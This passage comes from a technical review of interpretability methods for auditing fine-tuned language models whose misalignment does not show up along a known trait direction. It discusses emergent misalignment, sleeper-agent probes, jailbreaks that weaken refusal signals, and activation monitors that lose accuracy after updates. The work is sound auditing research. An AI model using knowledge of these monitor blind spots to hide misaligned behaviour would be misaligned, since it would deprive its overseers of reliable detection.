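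Ablation results also suggest this. Removing the misalignment direction from the residual stream at layer 24 reduced misalignment by 76%, while removing it at every layer reduced misalignment by 98%. Part of the difference could come from movement that appears after layer 24. But ablation can have a large effect without any movement, as in fine-tune D, so these figures are not conclusive. The auditor can check more directly by projecting the shift onto each layer's own trait direction, especially after the first layer that training changed.

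### Persona-model collapse

The tests so far look for a feature whose average strength has changed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests a different kind of change, in which harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct, perhaps in addition to making its usual character worse. The average position along an "evil" direction could then stay the same while the representations around it deteriorated.

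They asked models to answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values, with ratings from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 characters. Each character answered every question ten times. Two metrics summarise the answers. Susceptibility, *S*, measures how much the characters' average ratings differ from one another, and robustness, *R*, measures how consistently a character repeats its own answer:

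$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\operatorname{SD}_p(\mu_{pq}), \qquad R = \left[\frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}\right]^{-1}$$

Here *P* is the set of characters and *Q* the set of questions. For character *p* and question *q*, μ is the average rating and σ is the standard deviation over the ten repetitions.

Across four model families, training on insecure code raised *S* by an average of 70% and lowered *R* by 75%. Training on secure code also lowered *R*, by 60%, so much of the instability came from training on code, whether secure or insecure. Because *R* is a reciprocal, these falls mean that the spread of repeated answers grew to roughly 4 times its original size after insecure code and 2.5 times after secure code.

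Costa and Vicente interpret the higher *S* as a loss of nuance, not as evidence against collapse. The characters' average answers moved further apart, but the models had also started to choose the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The two metrics are therefore not independent evidence, because a model that uses only the extremes will tend to separate its characters more widely, and any inconsistency will produce a larger jump in its ratings.

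The models could still follow instructions. All three versions of GPT-4o answered 300 out of 300 questions correctly on a lookup task with the same answer format, and training on insecure code caused no detectable loss on a general knowledge test in any model family. A simple switch to an evil character also poorly explains the answers. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they answered without a role.

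To look for a matching internal change, Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 role-play instructions and recorded the activation at the last prompt token for each. They then calculated the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where each λ is the variance along one of the main directions in which the characters' activations differ. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio is 10. If it all lies along one, the ratio is 1. Moving every character by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged, so it measures something that the projection of an average shift can't.

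At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure-code model. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tunes differed by only about half a percentage point. Each fine-tune was run only once, and both badly damaged the model. Its coherence score on open-ended questions fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after secure code and 51.2 after insecure code. The behavioural results for GPT-4o are more convincing, because its coherence stayed above 95 in both versions.

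Researchers who compared role representations in fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models found the opposite change, with the participation ratio rising in every model, including the controls that were not misaligned. These researchers averaged activations over answers written in each role, while Costa and Vicente used the last token of the instruction, which may explain the difference. Neither group tested whether changing this geometry alters behaviour. For now, an auditor could use *S*, *R* and the participation ratio to look for damage that a single projection would miss, but a change in them would not show why the model misbehaves.

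### Large shifts in well-behaved models

An auditor who looks beyond the trait direction will almost certainly find some change, because fine-tuning moves activations a long way even when behaviour stays good. Drake and Eberstadt call the direction from the base model to the instruct model the alignment axis. Activations moved back along this axis in their rank-32 runs, as described earlier, and also after full fine-tuning. In all four kinds of fine-tune that started from the instruct model (insecure or secure code, with either method), the shift had a cosine between −0.75 and −0.80 with the axis.

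This erosion of alignment does not by itself explain the misbehaviour, because the fully fine-tuned models had eroded as far as any of the others and almost never gave misaligned answers. An auditor could easily mistake it for the cause, since a model that has moved back towards its untrained state might plausibly have lost its good behaviour. The alignment axis was also nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04 in the instruct models, so a large movement along one need not show up on the other.

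This could be consistent with the finding that restoring the assistant persona suppresses misalignment, if losing helpful features makes a model vulnerable without making it harmful by itself. That would also explain why subtracting those features from GPT-4o had so little effect. However, the experiments used different models and training data, and nobody has shown that the alignment axis in Qwen contains the same features as the assistant persona in GPT-4o.

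Researchers found a similarly unspecific change when they compared roles in Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They calculated an average activation for each of 48 to 200 roles, before and after fine-tuning. Most of the movement was a single shift of all the roles in broadly the same direction. The same kind of shift appeared in a control model that had stayed aligned, so its presence doesn't show that a model is misaligned.

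Within each model family, fine-tunes whose assistant role had moved further from the other roles had higher rates of misalignment. Each family had only three to five fine-tunes, and only Qwen had enough for a meaningful significance test. Although the global shift looked similar in Qwen and Llama, steering against it reduced misalignment in Qwen but not in Llama, where the shift did not line up with the difference between misaligned and aligned activations.

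A feature with a known causal role can become more active without measurable misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Their test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

### Testing a candidate feature

A change in a feature's average activation only makes the feature a candidate cause, so the auditor has to intervene on it. The auditor can test whether adding the feature to the original model causes the behaviour and whether subtracting it from the fine-tuned model suppresses the behaviour. Even if both interventions work, fine-tuning may not have relied on the feature, because the steering may be much stronger than the change that training produced. For example, restoring the assistant persona might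 suppress misbehaviour that has some other cause.

A more specific test is to undo only the change that fine-tuning made. The auditor can subtract Δ*ā*ⱼ**d**ⱼ from the fine-tuned model's activations, which returns the feature's average contribution to its original level. Before doing so, she should remove the part of **d**ⱼ that lies along the trait direction:

$$\mathbf{d}_j^{\perp} = \mathbf{d}_j - (\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

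Subtracting Δ*ā*ⱼ**d**ⱼ^⊥ leaves the projection at that layer unchanged. If misbehaviour still falls, the feature affects it in a way that the projection at that layer does not measure. The trait could still be involved at later layers, as the rank-1 adapter suggests, so she should also measure the projection there.

She needs controls for this test, such as a random vector of the same length and a feature that rose by a similar amount in a matched benign fine-tune. If either works as well as the candidate, the effect is not specific to the candidate. She should also use new prompts, because features chosen for their effect on one set of prompts will tend to look stronger on that set than on others. Steering can also damage the text. OpenAI reports that steering GPT-4o strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made its answers incoherent or cut them short, and compares adding a single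 vector to using a "blunt instrument".

If no single feature passes, the auditor can reset several together, since the behaviour may depend on a combination. If that also fails, the dictionary may be inadequate. An autoencoder trained on the original model can describe the fine-tuned model only with features it has already learned, and the rest becomes reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues expected their autoencoder to remain usable because their fine-tuning was brief. For longer training, they suggest alternatives such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from the activations of both models.

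## New or rotated representations of the trait

Training may have changed what the auditor's trait direction means, which she has so far assumed is the same in both models. If the fine-tuned model now represents the trait along a different direction, her projection could be flat because she is measuring along the old one.

She needs to separate three cases. Training may have added a second direction for the trait while the old one still works. It may have moved the trait to a new direction, so that the old one has lost its effect, as in fine-tune C of the toy model. Or the trait direction may be unchanged and only the average background activation has moved, by the same vector **b** for kind and cruel answers alike. In that last case, extracting the direction again gives the original result, because **b** cancels:

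$$(\mathbf{m}^{\text{show}}+\mathbf{b})-(\mathbf{m}^{\text{suppress}}+\mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{m}^{\text{show}}-\mathbf{m}^{\text{suppress}} = \mathbf{v}$$

If **b** is perpendicular to **v**, the projection stays flat too, as in fine-tune B.

The table below shows the three cases in the toy model. Each fine-tuned model has a flat projection and gives misaligned answers 50% of the time. The last four rows show how much the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise when the auditor adds two units along a direction. In the first column, prompts that ask for the trait raise the first and third entries equally.

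| | Second direction added | Trait moved | Background moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h** after fine-tuning | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 2.67, 0) |
| **w** after fine-tuning | (2, 1.5, 2) | (0, 1.5, 2) | (2, 1.5, 0) |
| Re-extracted direction | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Cosine with the original direction | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Original direction, original model | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Original direction, fine-tuned model | 4 | 0 | 4 |
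| Re-extracted direction, original model | 2.8 | 0 | 4 |
| Re-extracted direction, fine-tuned model | 5.7 | 4 | 4 |

When training has added a direction, the re-extracted vector mixes the old direction with the new one. Removing the old direction leaves (0, 0, 1), which raises the log-odds by 4 in the fine-tuned model and has no effect in the original model.

### Extracting the direction again

The test has three steps:

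1. Build the direction again in the fine-tuned model, with the same system prompts, questions, judge, layer and token position as before.
2. Compare it with the original direction.
3. Steer each model with each direction.

Two models given identical prompts may not produce comparable answers. A misaligned model may refuse less often, and may stay cruel even when the system prompt asks for kindness. The judge would then discard different answers for each model, and the two directions would be computed from different text. To rule this out, the auditor can again run both models on one fixed set of answers and compute the difference of means in each.

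A direction built from system prompts also captures only how the model represents a trait on request. A fine-tuned model might represent requested cruelty just as before and produce its unrequested misbehaviour in another way. The auditor should therefore build a second direction from the fine-tuned model's own misaligned and aligned answers to ordinary questions, as Drake and Eberstadt did. This requires enough misaligned answers. They had between 38 and 177 for each harmful dataset, and left one training seed out of an experiment because only one of its 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned.

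The original model rarely gives misaligned answers, but it can be run on the fine-tuned model's answers. If its activations already separate the misaligned answers from the aligned ones along the re-extracted direction, the direction is not new. Drake and Eberstadt looked for their misalignment direction in the Qwen base model and found that it separated the two kinds of answer with an AUC of about 0.89. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned answer scores higher than a randomly chosen aligned one, so 0.5 is chance. It ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across four training seeds and fell to chance with shuffled labels. In these models, LoRA seems to have strengthened a direction that the base model already had.

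### How much agreement to expect

Two estimates of the same direction never agree perfectly, so a cosine below 1 does not show that the trait's direction has rotated. The auditor needs to compare it with a ceiling, the cosine she would get if nothing relevant had changed.

Sampling a limited number of answers caused little of the disagreement between directions in Drake and Eberstadt's data. When they split the answers in half and built a direction from each half, the estimated reliability was about 0.98. Differences between training runs mattered far more. Directions from models trained on the same insecure code with different random seeds had cosines of only 0.75 to 0.84, or angles of roughly 33 to 41 degrees. An auditor who found a cosine of 0.80 between the directions of two fine-tunes would therefore have no reason to think that the models represented misalignment differently.

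That ceiling applies to two fine-tunes on the same data. A better ceiling for comparing an original model with its fine-tune comes from extracting the direction again in several benign fine-tunes and measuring the cosine similarity of each with the original direction. If those cosines are all around 0.95, a cosine of 0.80 for the harmful fine-tune suggests some rotation.

She also needs a lower baseline, and random directions would set it too low, as they would for projections. Drake and Eberstadt therefore compared the misalignment direction with one for sentiment, which has no obvious connection to misalignment.

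Unrelated directions can overlap simply because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened cosine of two vectors **u** and **v** is

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{u}}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}}}$$

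The vectors **u** = (3, 1) and **v** = (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8, and all of this apparent agreement comes from the first axis. If the standard deviation of activations is three times as large along the first axis as along the second, whitening turns the vectors into multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine drops to 0.

Drake and Eberstadt found a similar drop when they compared the misalignment directions from the base and instruct versions of their 32-billion-parameter model. The raw cosine was about 0.80, as high as the agreement between seeds, but the whitened cosine was about 0.31, which is still clearly above zero. For the directions from two of their harmful-advice datasets, the cosine fell even more, from 0.57 to 0.04.

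Whitening magnifies the noise in directions where activations vary little, because it divides by a very small variance. To limit this, researchers usually add a small constant to the variances first. The base-instruct cosine stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 when Drake and Eberstadt varied this constant tenfold, so their result does not depend on it. The auditor should use one covariance matrix for both models, whiten the ceiling and the floor in the same way, and report the raw cosines as well.

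### Steering each model with each direction

Even a whitened cosine measures only geometry. Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 might have the same effect on behaviour if the later layers respond only to the part they share. Steering with each direction directly tests whether their effects match.

Drake and Eberstadt came closest with what they call a transplant, in which they took a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. They sampled 2,000 answers in each condition:

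| Source of the direction | Model steered | Misaligned rate | Random direction | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned fine-tune of the instruct model | Base model | 3.55% | 0.90% | 0.55% |
| Misaligned fine-tune of the base model | Model trained on secure code | 3.35% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

In both cases the imported direction caused several times as much misalignment as a random one. A direction can therefore keep some of its effect in a model with a different training history, even though directions from the base and instruct versions agree only modestly after whitening. But the effect is small: in three further seeds, the imported direction produced an average misalignment rate of 2.83%, against about 1.1% for random directions.

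Drake and Eberstadt did not run the full four-way test, which would steer both an original model and its own fine-tune with both the old and the re-extracted direction. Their result therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning added a new direction or moved the old one.

An auditor running all four combinations should give the steering vectors the same length and try several strengths, with a random direction as a control at each strength. As with patching, she should measure the log-probability margin rather than the misaligned rate. She should also subtract each direction from the fine-tuned model. If the trait has moved, subtracting the old direction should do little and subtracting the new one should restore good behaviour.

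The old direction can have a weaker effect on the fine-tuned model even if the trait is still represented along it. If the re-extracted direction matches the old one but steering with it affects the two models differently, the later layers have probably changed how they process it.

### Probes that stop working after fine-tuning

Most of the evidence for rotation comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a property of the text. A linear probe scores an activation by its component along a fixed direction, much as a trait projection does. If fine-tuning rotates the representation, a probe trained on the original model should be less accurate on the fine-tuned one.

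In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged after various updates to the models. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests, and in about one in seven it fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests.

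A uniform shift of the background can't cause these losses. Adding the same vector to every activation changes every probe score by the same amount, so the ranking of the scores, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. A uniform shift can still make a probe with a fixed threshold misclassify examples. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmful answers drifted across a frozen probe's boundary during training but remained separable from harmless ones.

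The information that Duan's probes detected mostly survived the model updates. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases Duan checked. This is consistent with rotation, but also with the old direction still carrying the information after training added unrelated variation along it. A new probe could avoid that variation by using a slightly different direction. Duan describes the study as behavioural and leaves open which internal directions moved.

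*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift in activations. Full recovery also required stretching or shearing along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. A representation may therefore change in ways other than rotation, and a single angle between the old and new directions may miss part of that change.

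In Duan's tests, the probe for personal information deteriorated 57% of the time and the one for refusals only 8%, even though one of the LoRA adapters had been trained on refusal and safety behaviour, so retraining a behaviour need not disturb the direction that tracks it. However, probes that used the model's answers lost more AUC than probes that used the prompts (0.082 against 0.030 in 12 comparisons), and auditors usually measure character traits on answers.

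Duan also found a simple repair. He ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a linear map from the updated model's activations to the original's, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this either recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought it back above 0.70. An auditor should use the method with care, because a map fitted to make the fine-tuned model's activations resemble the original's may remove the change in character that she is trying to measure. The method is safer for checking whether a direction still separates examples of a trait than for measuring how far a model has moved along it.

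### Rotation without loss of function

A probe can also keep working after the direction it relies on has rotated considerably. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. Developers had made the reasoning models by distillation, in this case fine-tuning on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger model, over a hundred times as many as the insecure-code dataset contains.

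The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82), but the AUC of the transferred probes changed by at most 0.027 on the original test set, and some probes improved. In the reasoning models, rotation alone would have left the old probe with 82% to 86% of its separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but it kept 88% to 98%.

The rotation was not specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, and distillation turned them by comparable amounts. An auditor therefore has good reason to extract a few control directions along with the trait direction. If the controls all turn by 25 degrees, a 25-degree turn in the "evil" direction is weak evidence of a change in character.

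These results do not directly contradict Duan's, because the probes, models and training differed. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, the same set of prompts on which Tsatsos trained his probes. Some of Tsatsos's probes responded to alarming wording as well as to real harm. On a second test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A direction for alarming words may persist through training more easily than one for a character trait.

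### New directions in the weights

The weights provide a separate argument for new representations. Any weight matrix is a sum of parts, ranked by strength, that each respond to one input direction and write along one output direction. Drake and Eberstadt cite a finding by Shuttleworth and colleagues that LoRA adds strong parts, called intruder dimensions, that have no close counterpart in the original matrix. Full fine-tuning mostly keeps the original parts. After LoRA, a layer may therefore write strongly along a direction it hardly used before.

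This makes a new trait direction possible, but an intruder dimension may also be unrelated to character or write along an existing trait direction. For insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt's measurements favour an existing direction. They calculated how strongly each weight update pointed along the misalignment direction compared with a random update of equal size. The ratio was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code in the instruct model, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code, and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either dataset. Some of the excess may arise because they derived the direction from LoRA models, but an update that had moved misalignment to an entirely new direction should show no excess.

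They also note that a change of representation would shrink a projection towards zero, whereas full fine-tuning reversed its sign. More exactly, rotating a direction by an angle θ multiplies its component along the old direction by cos θ, which is negative only when θ exceeds 90 degrees. Rotation is therefore a more likely explanation for a flat projection than for a strongly negative one.

### Stability of personality directions

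Aneja, Mittal and colleagues give the most direct evidence against rotation in *Intrinsic Guardrails* (ICML 2026). They built directions for the "Big Five" personality traits, the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and traits studied in language models, such as evil and sycophancy. They report that the geometry of these directions was "highly stable" between aligned models and fine-tunes with emergent misalignment.

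Stable angles between personality directions do not rule out rotation, because fine-tuning could turn every direction in the same way, moving each one but preserving the angles between them. The steering results are better evidence. Aneja and colleagues extracted vectors from an instruct model and used them unchanged to control misalignment in the corrupted fine-tunes. Ablating the "evil" vector, or a related vector for social good and bad, raised misalignment rates above 40%, and amplifying these vectors lowered the rates below 3%. If the trait had moved and its old direction had lost its effect, neither intervention should have worked.

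Surprisingly, removing an "evil" direction increased misalignment, whereas removing Drake and Eberstadt's direction reduced it. Perhaps a vector built from prompts for evil captures the model's ability to tell good conduct from bad, and a model without this ability behaves worse. Drake and Eberstadt's direction came from misaligned answers and may capture the tendency to produce them. In the four-way test, the auditor should therefore check for both increases and decreases in misalignment before concluding that an old vector has lost its effect.

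Aneja and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the trait having moved entirely to a new direction, but only weak evidence against training having added a second one, since the old vector can keep working alongside it. The result also concerns corrupted fine-tunes in general, not specifically those with a flat projection. Tsatsos cites related evidence from "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions for detecting the trigger transferred between sleeper agents with different hidden goals, provided they shared a base model.

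There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning can rotate directions related to character. In the comparison of roles in Qwen, Llama and Gemma described earlier, researchers measured the angle between the original and fine-tuned versions of the axis that separates the default assistant from other roles. The axis turned least in a control model that had stayed aligned. But it turned as much in a control that had become incoherent without becoming misaligned as in the misaligned models, so the rotation may be a sign of general damage.

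None of these studies found a character trait whose old direction had stopped working and been replaced by a new one, and none ran all four steering combinations on a character trait. The evidence for a moved trait therefore comes from probes for other properties, and even there much of the detectable information survived. An added direction fits the evidence better, because the old vectors would still work, but nobody has isolated one in a misaligned model whose projection onto the known direction stayed flat.

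## The same representation read differently by later layers

Fine-tuning may also leave a trait direction and the activations along it unchanged, but change how later layers respond to those activations. This is fine-tune D in the toy model. Extracting the direction again would give the original vector, and two-way patching would trace the behaviour to the fine-tuned model's later layers.

### Gain, threshold and new links

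Fine-tuning can change how later layers respond to the same representation in at least three ways. The layers can respond more strongly to the trait (a larger gain), change the output at a lower level of the trait (a lower threshold), or start using a part of the activation that previously had no effect on them (a new link).

The table below shows all three in the toy model. The activation is now **h** = (1, 0, 2) in every row, and the log-odds of a misaligned answer are **w**·**h** − *b*, where *b* is the threshold. The original later layers give the third entry no weight, so the original model still gives misaligned answers 1.8% of the time.

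| Later layers | **w** | *b* | Misaligned rate | Effect of one unit along **v** | Effect of one unit of the third entry | Rate after ablating **v** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1.5, 0) | 6 | 1.8% | 2 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Larger gain | (6, 1.5, 0) | 6 | 50% | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Lower threshold | (2, 1.5, 0) | 2 | 50% | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| New link | (2, 1.5, 2) | 6 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 12% |

Steering both models along **v** by the same amount reveals a larger gain in the fine-tuned model, where the effect is three times as large. Steering can't distinguish a lower threshold from a new link, because neither changes the effect of **v**.

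Comparing prompts can distinguish a lower threshold, a new link and a larger gain. A lower threshold raises the log-odds equally on every prompt, while a new link raises them only on prompts that activate the third entry. If that entry represented medical topics, the model would misbehave on medical questions and hardly anywhere else. A larger gain has the most effect on prompts where the original model's projection was already high. The auditor can therefore plot each prompt's change in log-probability margin against the original model's projection on that prompt.

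### Training only the last three layers

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, training either all the layers or only three consecutive ones, with the rest frozen. When they trained only the last three layers (45 to 47 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, counting from 0), the changes they produced must lie in those layers.

The training data were dangerous answers to questions about either medicine or extreme sports. Another model then judged how often each fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers in its training domain and in others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself (DIY) repairs. Repeating the training with different learning rates and other settings gave many pairs of rates for each combination of domains. These pairs fall close to a straight line after a probit transform:

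$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{training}})$$

Here *p* is the share of unsafe answers in a domain, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2, which spreads out rates that bunch together near 0% and 100%. The slope β measures how much the behaviour in the other domain increases as the model learns it in the training domain.

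The slope from medical advice to DIY advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trainable and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose both lines predict 10% unsafe DIY answers when half of the medical answers are unsafe. Raising the medical rate to 98% would raise the DIY rate to about 50% with the steeper slope, but only to 30% with the shallower one.

The real lines can start at different heights, so the slopes alone don't show which kind of training spreads the behaviour less. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also matched runs whose unsafe rates in the training domain were within two percentage points. Each of the 302 pairs had one run with the first three layers trained and one with the last three. Across all comparisons, training the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the unsafe rate in other domains by a median of only 2 points. Much of this weak result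 came from runs that had barely learned the behaviour. Where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, the median difference was 28 points, and training the last three layers spread the behaviour less in 94% of 376 comparisons.

This is good evidence that late layers can learn unsafe behaviour without spreading it widely, though about three quarters of the full set of comparisons came from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The other models show the same pattern. Training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 combinations of model and domains. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training every layer. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), both common ways of restraining training, moved it by at most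 0.13.

The behaviour was mostly reckless advice, which is milder than what other studies count as misalignment. Of about 547,000 answers to medical and DIY questions, the main rubric classed 25.4% as unsafe, while the rubric Betley and colleagues used for emergent misalignment classed only 4.3% as misaligned. The first three layers gave the steeper slope under both rubrics. Because reckless advice is milder, an auditor's "evil" direction might respond weakly to it wherever in the model the training took place.

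### Why a mid-layer projection stays at zero

Mukherjee and colleagues did not project these models onto a trait direction, so what follows is an inference from how the models work. At token *t*, layer ℓ adds a vector to the residual stream that depends only on the activations at that token and earlier ones:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell+1,t} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t} + F_\ell(\mathbf{h}_{\ell,1},\dots,\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t})$$

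Suppose the original model and a version with only layers 45 to 47 trained are given the same text. Both start from the same token vectors. Layers 0 to 44 are also the same in both, so the activations entering every layer up to and including layer 45 are the same.

The activation shift at each of these layers is therefore zero, apart from rounding error. A projection at layer 24 can't detect the change, even if the model now gives unsafe answers to most medical questions. Projecting onto a different direction at that layer wouldn't detect it either, because the off-direction change is also zero. A sparse autoencoder would show no change in any feature's activation, and extracting the trait direction again from a fixed set of answers would return the same vector.

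Even harmless fine-tuning moves activations, so if the shift were exactly zero, the auditor would know that training had not changed the lower layers. She could confirm this by comparing the two models' weights.

The projection may still shift if each model is measured on its own answers. At a frozen layer, the new weights contribute nothing to this shift, so all of it comes from the difference in text. If unsafe answers activate the trait direction, the projection will rise, but the original model would have the same projection on those answers. The rise is then evidence about the text, not about a change inside the model. At the last token of a single-turn prompt, the fine-tuned model has not yet written anything, so the shift there is zero.

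### What the last layers respond to

This argument shows that the trained layers respond differently to the same activation, but not that they respond differently to the *trait*. The layers might have learned to produce worse advice whenever the activation indicates a medical question, which would be a new link to a topic. That would explain why the behaviour spreads less, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not establish the cause.

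Some of their other results suggest that the depth effect has little to do with character. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers again gave shallower slopes between performance on the original test set and on others. This task involved no character trait, and they scored it using reference answers, without a judge. For sycophancy, by contrast, depth made almost no difference. Whether they trained the first three layers or the last three, models became about as sycophantic in other domains as in the training domain.

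Steering did not reproduce the depth effect either. Adding an "unsafe" direction to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had the most effect at middle layers, and the slope between domains showed no consistent trend with depth. This supports the earlier warning that the layer where a direction steers best may not be the layer that fine-tuning changed.

Ablating **v** at a middle layer of both models could show whether the last layers use the trait direction. A larger fall in log-odds in the fine-tuned model would indicate a larger gain. Equal falls would suggest a lower threshold or a new link, and swapping attention heads between the models could then help narrow down the cause.

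Few developers train only the last three layers, so an exactly zero shift should be unusual, but changes concentrated in late layers may be more common. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks mostly added "wrappers" in late layers around abilities the model already had. If a fine-tune works this way, the shift measured at an earlier layer might be small but not exactly zero, and the auditor would have to compare it with the shift from a benign fine-tune to tell it from noise.

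### Readable in the activations but not expressed

A model can also represent a trait without acting on it. Drake and Eberstadt describe this gap in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, where their misalignment direction separated misaligned from aligned answers with an AUC of about 0.89. Yet they report that steering the model along this direction mostly damaged its coherence and did not produce coherent misaligned answers. A high AUC shows that the activations contain the information, but the later layers may make little use of it.

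Their other results conflict with this account. In the transplant described earlier, an imported direction made 3.55% of the base model's answers misaligned. Among coherent answers the figure was 4.92%, which implies that about 72% of all answers were still coherent. In a further test with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model again expressed the misalignment, while two instruction-tuned models resisted it. This would place the gap in the instruction-tuned models, not the base model. The test used a single training seed and 400 answers per condition, so it is not conclusive.

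Whichever account is right, the same kind of steering had different effects in models that share their pretraining, as would happen if later layers read the same representation differently. This is indirect evidence for the auditor, because Drake and Eberstadt did not compare an original model with a fine-tuned version whose projection onto the trait direction had not changed.

The gap between behaviour and the trait direction has been linked to a difference between prompt formats. After LoRA training on insecure code, a model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in the plain-text format used for training, but only 2.1% of the time in its usual chat format. The weights were the same in both cases, but the activations probably differed because the two formats contain different tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the later layers. Measuring the activations' projection onto the trait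 direction in both formats would help. If it rose equally in both but the misaligned rate did not, something other than the trait component must account for the difference in behaviour.

### Harmfulness without refusal

Research on refusal gives a clearer example of a representation that stays in place while behaviour changes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. When they removed the formatting tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 and 17 points. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms largely at the formatting tokens.

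Zhao and colleagues used the models' mistakes to find out what each position encodes. They computed the average activation for harmful requests that a model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which average the mistakes resembled more. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted resembled the refused harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they resembled the accepted harmless requests, although in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in later layers. The last instruction token therefore mainly encodes whether a request is harmful, and the last formatting token mainly encodes whether the model will refuse it.

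A steering experiment supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and added a question asking whether each request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. If both directions represented harmfulness, both should have changed the answer.

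Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and the internal harmfulness signal barely changed. Some jailbreak prompts had a similar effect without any training, weakening the refusal signal but leaving much of the harmfulness signal intact. They propose using the harmfulness signal to detect unsafe requests, and report that this matches or beats Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for that purpose, and withstands fine-tuning attacks.

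This resembles the auditor's problem, because behaviour changed clearly while activations along a known direction hardly moved. But the harmfulness direction represents whether the request is harmful, not the model's character. A kind model and a cruel one could both represent a request for a bomb recipe as harmful, so a flat projection along this direction would be little evidence of either model's character. The fine-tuned models may also have changed at the formatting tokens, where refusal is encoded. An auditor could then find something like fine-tune D at the last instruction token and a clear movement along the refusal direction a few tokens later.

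Other work only partly supports the claim that harmfulness signals persist. Tsatsos's harmfulness probes kept working after extensive distillation, but Duan found that LoRA fine-tuning often made probes less accurate. The auditor should therefore recheck a harmfulness direction after each fine-tune.

### Toxicity after preference training

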